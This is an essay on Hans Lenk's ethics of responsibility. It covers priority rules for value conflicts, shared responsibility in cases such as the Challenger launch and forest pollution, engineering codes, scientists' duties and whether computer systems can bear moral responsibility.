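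An engineer who refuses an order to open a valve that would harm a river may lose his job. Lenk wrote in 1997 that engineers do not have to become martyrs by losing their jobs, but that they also must not close their eyes and carry out unethical or illegal orders. If the engineer must either obey or be dismissed, he cannot follow both. Perhaps Lenk means that refusal is compulsory, while further steps, such as going to a newspaper, are optional if the engineer would lose his livelihood by taking them. That division would be reasonable, but he would still have to risk his job, and the river would be unprotected if a colleague opened the valve instead.

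The answer is less clear if the waste is only slightly warmer than the permit allows and the engineer alone supports two children. His responsibility to them is direct, whereas any effect on the fish is remote and probably minor, so Lenk's eighth rule favours the children. The engineer's higher-level duty to obey the law still counts against the discharge, as does the public interest in having firms respect their permits. The rules identify the competing considerations, but the engineer has to decide how much a small breach of the law matters.

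### Where the rules conflict

In 1997 and 2002, Lenk's third rule allowed people to choose either the least damage or the greatest utility, although his fourth rule ranks avoiding harm above benefit. Suppose a council is comparing two routes for a road. One would destroy part of a garden and save drivers a little time, while the other would destroy an orchard and save them a great deal. The third rule permitted either route. Lenk corrected this inconsistency in 2020 by dropping the reference to utility, so under the revised rule the council should choose the route through the garden.

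The repair also shows that if avoiding harm always came before benefit, the council should not build a road at all, since without one nobody would lose even part of a garden. Lenk avoids this conclusion only because his fourth rule also requires people to weigh benefits against harms. Weighing lets a large enough benefit justify a small harm, which a strict ranking never allows. The sensible solution would be to rank serious harms above benefits and let people weigh minor ones, but Lenk gives no threshold for separating serious harms from minor ones.

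The earlier lists had a similar conflict between individual rights and the common good, because they put basic rights before utility but the common good before all other particular interests. If a right to refuse medical treatment counts as a particular interest, a government could cite the common good to override it. Lenk's 2020 wording prevents this by giving the common good precedence only over non-moral particular interests. A landowner may therefore have to accept a lower profit for a flood barrier, but the authorities may not sacrifice his life for it.

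This still leaves conflicts between one person's rights and another's. In an epidemic, quarantine restricts some people's liberty to protect other people's lives. The second rule helps somewhat here, because a short quarantine with full pay is a compromise that takes both sides seriously. It helps much less when a doctor has two dying patients and one ventilator, because she cannot divide the ventilator between them. She can still consider them equally, perhaps by drawing lots.

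Concrete humanity causes the most trouble, because respect for human rights is itself a universal principle. If humane treatment of the people affected comes before universal principles, a manager might hide a colleague's safety violation because he knows the colleague's family and cannot picture the strangers at risk. People endangered by a faulty product are usually anonymous until the accident happens, so a rule that favours concrete people could easily work against them. Lenk surely does not want this. In 2020 he describes the rule as a weighing of goods that is compatible with human and social needs, which suggests a more modest reading: basic rights would come first, and concrete humanity would guide the weighing that follows. The benefits clerk could still help the homeless man, since nobody has a basic right to see a deadline enforced.

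The rules on nature and future generations are harder to interpret in this way. Lenk puts human needs before the environment when the two conflict, but he also treats whatever an ecosystem as a whole depends on as paramount. He comments that human needs come first in an emergency, which reconciles the two rules in a famine. This helps less with slow damage such as climate change, where each year's jobs and heating bills can seem more urgent than harm in the next century. Lenk also gives the interests of future generations "very high priority" but does not say over what, so this is an aim rather than a ranking.

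Lenk qualifies his rules with words such as "usually" and "generally", which leave further cases open. He has good reason to do so, since a rule that direct responsibility always comes first would allow a factory owner to protect today's wages by poisoning the groundwater for a century. But people who accept his exception for serious and lasting consequences can still disagree about whether twenty years of mild pollution qualifies.

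A more fundamental objection appears in a teacher-training handout, Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Vorrangregeln bei Wertkonflikten (Güterabwägung)*, which refers readers to Lenk and Maring's rules. It quotes the philosopher Christoph Horn, who thinks one must ask what rational principles such priority rules rest on. Without an answer, a list may only record its author's intuitions. Lenk's mixed ethics gives a partial answer, in which rights limit what people may do to one another and consequences matter within those limits. This supports the core order quite well but does not explain why, for instance, personal responsibility should come before corporate responsibility.

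The handout nevertheless defends the use of such rules. It notes that philosophers disagree about the highest moral principles and did not design their general theories to settle individual cases. It recommends moving back and forth between intuitions and principles. Its guide to choosing the lesser evil is more detailed than Lenk's "least damage": other things being equal, people should prefer harm that is brief, reversible, unlikely or limited to a few people. These criteria can also conflict, as when a city must choose between a temporary water shortage for everyone and permanent damage to a few wells, but they at least clarify what people disagree about.

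In their modest defence of the rules, Lenk and Maring write that these can help solve conflicts, or at least sort them out and trace their sources, and that much work remains. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a formula. The rules give a clear answer when a firm wants to profit from a known and serious danger, and they show an employee that obedience is not his only duty.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of the longer lists. Between 1997 and 2020 Lenk doubled the number of rules and made two useful corrections, but he did not add a way to decide between conflicting rules. Calling the rules prima facie does not provide one, because anyone overriding a rule still needs to know which obligation is weightier. Lenk would have strengthened his theory more by explaining when a harm is serious enough to outrank a benefit than by adding ten more priorities.

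## Shared responsibility in technology and research

Priority rules help a person choose between two duties, but they are less helpful for working out who is responsible for a result that many people produced together. Lenk (1998) illustrates this problem in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts* with a story about winegrowers who wanted to thank their vicar with a barrel of wine. Each agreed to pour in two litres of his best wine, but at the celebration the vicar's first glass contained only water.

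Lenk took the story from a 1976 essay by W. A. Jöhr and does not know whether it happened. He asks whether everybody was responsible, or nobody, or each to a certain degree, and leaves the question open. If there were fifty growers, each could reason that nobody would notice two litres of water among ninety-eight litres of wine, and he would have been right if only he had cheated. Nor could one honest grower have saved the gift when all the others cheated. By Bochenski's causal test, then, no grower was responsible for the spoilt barrel. But each had still broken his promise, even though the others had done the same.

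Lenk distinguishes action within an organisation, where people have assigned tasks and superiors, from separate actions that add up to a result nobody planned. The barrel example falls between the two, because the growers agreed on a common gift but each filled his jug alone. Forest damage from air pollution is a clearer case of separate actions. Each factory's emissions may be within the legal limit and harmless by themselves, but together they kill the trees. No factory has broken a promise or a law, so it is harder to say what any of them did wrong.

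Lenk looks to the law for part of the answer and considers a model that would make all the relevant firms in a region jointly liable. A forest owner could sue any of them for the whole damage without proving which chimney had harmed which tree, and the firms would then bargain over their shares. Lenk doubts that this makes sense as a general rule, and a firm with good filters could object to paying for its neighbours' smoke. The model also settles only who pays, and Lenk thinks compensation is easier to divide than moral responsibility. It would be odd to say that each of ten firms had committed a tenth of a wrong, even though a court could order each to pay a tenth of the damages.

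Some damage may also have been unforeseeable. Lenk sees no way to hold people morally responsible for what they could not have known, although they may still have to pay for the damage. He discusses the philosopher Paul Thompson's proposal to treat exposing others to a risk as a separate action. A firm that releases a barely tested chemical is then responsible for taking the risk, even if it never expected the particular harm. This is a sensible extension, though it cannot cover dangers that nobody had any reason to suspect.

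### Influence and numbers

Lenk claims that moral responsibility depends on power, influence and knowledge, and that it does not shrink merely because more people take part. Both claims also apply to co-responsibility, the responsibility that each contributor personally bears for a joint result. Lenk wanted to develop the first claim with Earl MacCormac, a former science adviser to the state of North Carolina, by using graph theory, the mathematics of networks, to describe how central each person is to a decision. But he and Maring also write that moral responsibility is better described by comparisons than by percentages. One person can be more responsible than another even if nobody can say that she bears 40 per cent of the responsibility.

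With the second claim, Lenk opposes what he calls "Large Committee Irresponsibility", in which each member feels less responsible as the committee grows. In his 2020 chapter he mentions American expeditions to Mount Everest whose members made riskier decisions as a group than they would have made alone, even when their own lives were at stake. The research he cites for this effect is less one-sided than he suggests. Its title refers to "risky and cautious shifts", so groups can evidently make people more careful too.

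Lenk saw that the two claims can conflict, as they do in committees, and wrote in 1998 that there was "still much work to be done" to combine them. Part of the answer is to separate people's conduct from its effect. A member of a fifty-person committee that approves drug trials has less control over the result than a member of a committee of five, so she may be less responsible for it. But she is just as responsible for her own vote. She still has to read the file as carefully, and if she approves a dangerous trial unread, having forty-nine colleagues does not excuse her.

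This works less well for very large numbers of people. One driver among millions has almost no effect on a forest, and Lenk says that people with no potential influence on a system are not responsible for what it does. If that excuses one driver, it excuses them all, and nobody is responsible for the traffic. The most plausible reply is that drivers have more influence together than apart. Each can support and obey a law that requires cleaner engines, even if driving a little less would achieve nothing. Lenk himself proposes similar remedies for such cases: legal sanctions, financial incentives and clear property rights over public goods.

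Lenk and Maring suggest that committees use outside experts, review boards and an official devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the majority. These measures make it harder for a member to assume that somebody else has checked.

### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded 73 seconds after take-off in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. A rubber sealing ring had become brittle in the cold and failed. In Lenk's account, engineers at the rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol had predicted this the day before. Roger Boisjoly, the firm's expert on the rings, and Allan McDonald, its project leader, warned NASA that the rings could break in freezing temperatures. Robert Lund, a senior manager in the engineering department, supported them until his superior Jerry Mason told him, "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." Lund then consented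 to the launch, and NASA's project leader authorised it without mentioning any doubts.

Lenk asks who was responsible and how much, but he does not answer. His criteria of power, influence and knowledge allow a fairly definite comparison. Lund knew of the danger and had the authority to object. Lenk's account mentions no new evidence about the rings that could have changed Lund's mind, only Mason's instruction to think as a manager. A new role can give somebody new tasks, but it does not remove a universal moral responsibility, and the astronauts were in the same danger whether Lund acted as an engineer or a manager. He also could not simply blame Mason, since Lenk and Maring hold that following an order does not generally excuse the person who carries it out.

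Mason was at least as responsible as Lund. He was an engineer himself, had more authority, and used it to end the discussion. NASA's project leader also bears a large share if, as Lenk's account implies, he knew of the warnings. Officials above him who never heard of the warnings are less responsible for the launch itself, though they may have to answer for an organisation in which such warnings could fail to reach them. Boisjoly and McDonald, who knew the most and had the least power, did what their position required by telling the people who could stop the launch.

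Each of several people could probably have prevented this launch, but no single winegrower could have saved the barrel. Giving another person a veto does not reduce the power of those who already have one. Lenk's two claims are therefore compatible in a chain of approvals, and Lund, Mason and the project leader can each bear a high degree of responsibility. The claims conflict only where people's small contributions add up, as in a large vote or the pollution of a forest.

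Lenk uses the case to argue that managers and engineers do not have separate ethics, because technical and economic decisions overlap too much. His rule that safety comes before economy applies to both professions.

### Codes and the engineers' guideline VDI 3780

Lenk thinks engineers' codes of ethics are necessary but often ineffective, because those who follow the rules may suffer for it, while those who break them gain an advantage, especially if nobody finds out. Most engineers are also employees, so they depend on the firm whose orders they may have to refuse. After the Challenger accident, Boisjoly and McDonald were transferred to another department, which they regarded as a kind of punishment.

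Lenk and Maring want codes to have some legal status and employees with high ethical standards to have legal support when they come under pressure. They also recommend ethics committees and the teaching of real cases. Their general maxim is to have as many laws as necessary and as much individual initiative as possible. The maxim is hard to disagree with but gives little guidance, since people who disagree about regulation usually disagree about how much is necessary.

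Lenk helped write such a document as a member of the Association of German Engineers (VDI) working group that spent twelve years on VDI 3780, a guideline on technology assessment adopted in 1991. Technology assessment is the attempt to judge the consequences of a technology, preferably before it is built. Lenk reproduces the guideline's values in his 1997 article, and the table lists some of them.

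| Value | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Technical efficiency | reliability, precision, durability |
| Economic efficiency of firms | profitability, growth, security of the company |
| Public wealth | full employment, distributive justice |
| Safety | freedom from injury, low risk of failure or misuse |
| Health | physical and mental well-being, longer life |
| Environmental quality | protection of species and landscapes, low emissions |
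| Personal development and social life | privacy, creativity, participation, justice |

The list is useful because it is broad. Without it, an engineer planning a factory robot might consider precision and price but forget the workers' privacy or the jobs that will disappear. Lenk points out that the values can conflict, as when a firm can make more money by polluting a river.

The list gives no guidance in that case because it does not rank its values. Mason could have accepted all of them and still told Lund to think about the company. Lenk writes that codes should set priorities explicitly, and he commented in 1998 that safety, health and the environment have a kind of overriding function, but the list includes no such priority. A list of values also does not protect anyone who acts on them. The working group, however, wanted to make engineers more aware of values, not to issue decrees,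 and Lenk insists that no guideline can relieve engineers of the decision.

### Internal and external responsibility in research

Scientists have long had rules for dealing with one another. They should work carefully, report their results honestly and treat rivals fairly. Lenk calls these rules the profession's internal ethos and distinguishes it from external responsibility towards people whom research may affect. A chemist who kept flawless records while developing a poison gas would satisfy the internal ethos, but this would not reduce her external responsibility.

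Rudolf Mössbauer, a Nobel laureate in physics, said in a 1994 interview that there was no responsibility in basic research, which he described as trying to understand how nature works. He said applied physics was different, though he thought Germans exaggerated the problem even there. He added that nobody can simply forbid science, and that if Germany stopped its research, the work would continue elsewhere.

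Lenk contrasts Mössbauer's view with Einstein's letter to von Laue, in which Einstein pointed to conditions in Germany and warned that silent scholars left leadership to the blind and the irresponsible. Einstein asked where the world would be if Giordano Bruno or Voltaire had stayed silent too. A person could consistently agree with both physicists, since Mössbauer was talking about the consequences of discoveries and Einstein about a scholar's duty to speak out against a bad government.

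Mössbauer's remark that others would continue the research resembles the excuse of a winegrower who says that the barrel would have been watery even without him. Mössbauer's argument may be a good one against a national ban, but it does not show that the researcher is not responsible for what he does himself. The physicist Werner Buckel, whom Lenk quotes at length, adds that scientists gladly take responsibility for the good results of their discoveries. They can therefore hardly disclaim the bad ones on principle.

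The best argument on Mössbauer's side is that basic researchers cannot foresee how others will use their work. The biochemist Ernest Chain argued that holding scientists responsible for a discovery amounts to demanding that they know the result before they begin. This is convincing for discoveries like Hahn's discovery of fission. But Chain denied that even weapons researchers were responsible for the effects of their weapons. His argument does not support this, because somebody who designs a bomb knows what it is for.

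Lenk takes a middle position, which he calls co-responsibility without sole responsibility. He keeps the distinction between basic and applied research but treats the two as ends of a scale. In gene technology, for example, a laboratory method can become an application almost at once. A scientist's responsibility depends on what she can foresee and how close she is to the decisions. Her main responsibility is to prevent harm. Lenk thinks Buckel goes too far in asking scientists to reveal all conceivable consequences of their work, since nobody could do that.

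This position is more reasonable than either extreme, but it leaves difficult cases unresolved. For example, a virologist may know that her method could help both vaccine makers and terrorists. Lenk's account implies that she should consider the danger before publishing and discuss it with others, but it does not establish how likely misuse must be before she should keep the method secret.

### Oaths, commissions and institutions

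Several people have proposed an oath for scientists, modelled on the Hippocratic oath of doctors. In 1999, the physicist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Joseph Rotblat suggested that scientists promise not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people or the environment. Lenk likes the idea but expects little from it, because such a promise is hard to monitor or enforce, and breaking it can help a scientist's career. He cites Bernard Barber's 1976 study of American medical researchers, in which ambitious and less successful scientists were more inclined to disregard ethics in experiments on people.

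Lenk is more favourable to ethics commissions if their task is limited. A commission can examine a planned drug trial because it knows who will take the drug and roughly what the risks are. A permanent commission for the whole of science would have to predict discoveries and their consequences, which no group of experts can do. Lenk considers such general questions political.

Lenk's alternative is to make scientists more aware of their co-responsibility, especially by discussing cases during their training. In his 2020 chapter, he says this is apparently the only realistic solution. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that appeals to engineers fail without institutional support, since a young researcher who depends on her professor for a contract is in much the same position as an employed engineer. The chapter's closing theses are more consistent with that argument, because he also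 asks for procedures, sanctions and protection for experts who act morally.

In his 2020 chapter, Mieg puts institutions at the centre. He argues that the question of responsibility changed when science became an ordinary profession, one that requires qualifications but no longer heroism. West Germany had about 5,500 full-time professors in 1950 and about 34,000 in 1995. The eighteen signatories of the Göttingen Declaration could speak as members of a small elite, and Mieg regards their action as admirable but beyond the call of duty. Today's climate researchers can leave much of this work to the IPCC, the United Nations panel that summarises their findings for governments. It has more political weight than any individual could have.

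Professional bodies have also turned many ethical questions into rules. In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that fraud hardly occurred in science. The American National Academy of Sciences published a code of good practice in 1992, and the German Research Foundation (DFG), which funds much of the country's research, followed in 1998. The DFG's revised code of 2019 addresses universities and research institutes before individual scientists.

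Mieg's view fits Lenk's first claim well. If institutions have gained power and knowledge, they should bear more responsibility. It fits the second less well, since Mieg thinks individuals have gained some relief and are largely free to choose whether to engage with the public. Mieg also bases co-responsibility on the decision to join the profession, so a new doctoral student already has some responsibility for how science develops, whereas Lenk bases it on influence, of which she has very little.

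Mieg is surely right that a panel can explain climate change to governments better than thousands of separate researchers can. But institutions depend on individuals for information. NASA could have acted on the danger to *Challenger* only because Boisjoly and McDonald reported it, and a university cannot stop a dangerous experiment that nobody reports. Individual scientists may therefore have less to do than in 1957, but they still have to speak up when they know something their institution does not. Mieg himself says that professional rules work better in universities than in industrial laboratories, and better in human genetics than in information technology.

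Lenk and Mieg also disagree about a 2014 paper by the DFG and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, on security-relevant research. Lenk welcomes its attention to whistleblowers and to research with both civilian and military uses, but he calls it amateurish because it does not distinguish types of responsibility or rank them. Mieg replies that the paper was never meant as a code and that it served to settle the matter within the profession before the state stepped in, but he agrees that priority rules would have improved it.

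### Computer systems

In 1984 the German computer scientist Klaus Haefner proposed locating responsibility for some decisions "within the system". He reasoned that nobody can follow all the steps by which a large information system reaches a result, so no single person can be responsible for the result. Lenk discussed whether such systems can be morally responsible in a 1989 article in the computing journal *Informatik-Spektrum*. He rejected Haefner's view in his 1998 paper and again with Maring in 2002.

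One of Lenk's arguments is that if only the system is responsible, people can escape blame by saying that "the system did it". A bank clerk could refuse a loan on a program's advice, the bank could refer the customer to the programmers, and the programmers could say that the program had become too complicated for anyone to understand. This is a good reason not to hold a computer responsible in place of the people involved, but it does not prove that a computer cannot be responsible alongside them, as Lenk believes a corporation can be.

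To exclude that possibility, Lenk and Maring rely on their claim that computers are neither moral nor social beings. Engineers should make the machines more reliable, but people cannot hand over their own moral responsibility to them. Lenk and Maring admit that this thesis still needs elaboration. Lenk's definition of responsibility as owing somebody an account partly provides this, since the information systems of the 1980s could print a result but could not recognise that they owed the customer anything.

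Haefner's observation about complexity remains a problem even if Lenk is right about computers. Lenk and Maring hold that human beings are fully responsible for the use and misuse of technical systems, but Lenk also denies that people are morally responsible for what they could not have known. If a program makes a harmful error that nobody could have predicted, these two claims together seem to leave no one to blame. Thompson's idea about risk can resolve this problem in many cases. The bank's managers may have been unable to foresee the particular error, but they knew they were letting a program they did not understand decide about people's loans, and they can be responsible for choosing to do so.
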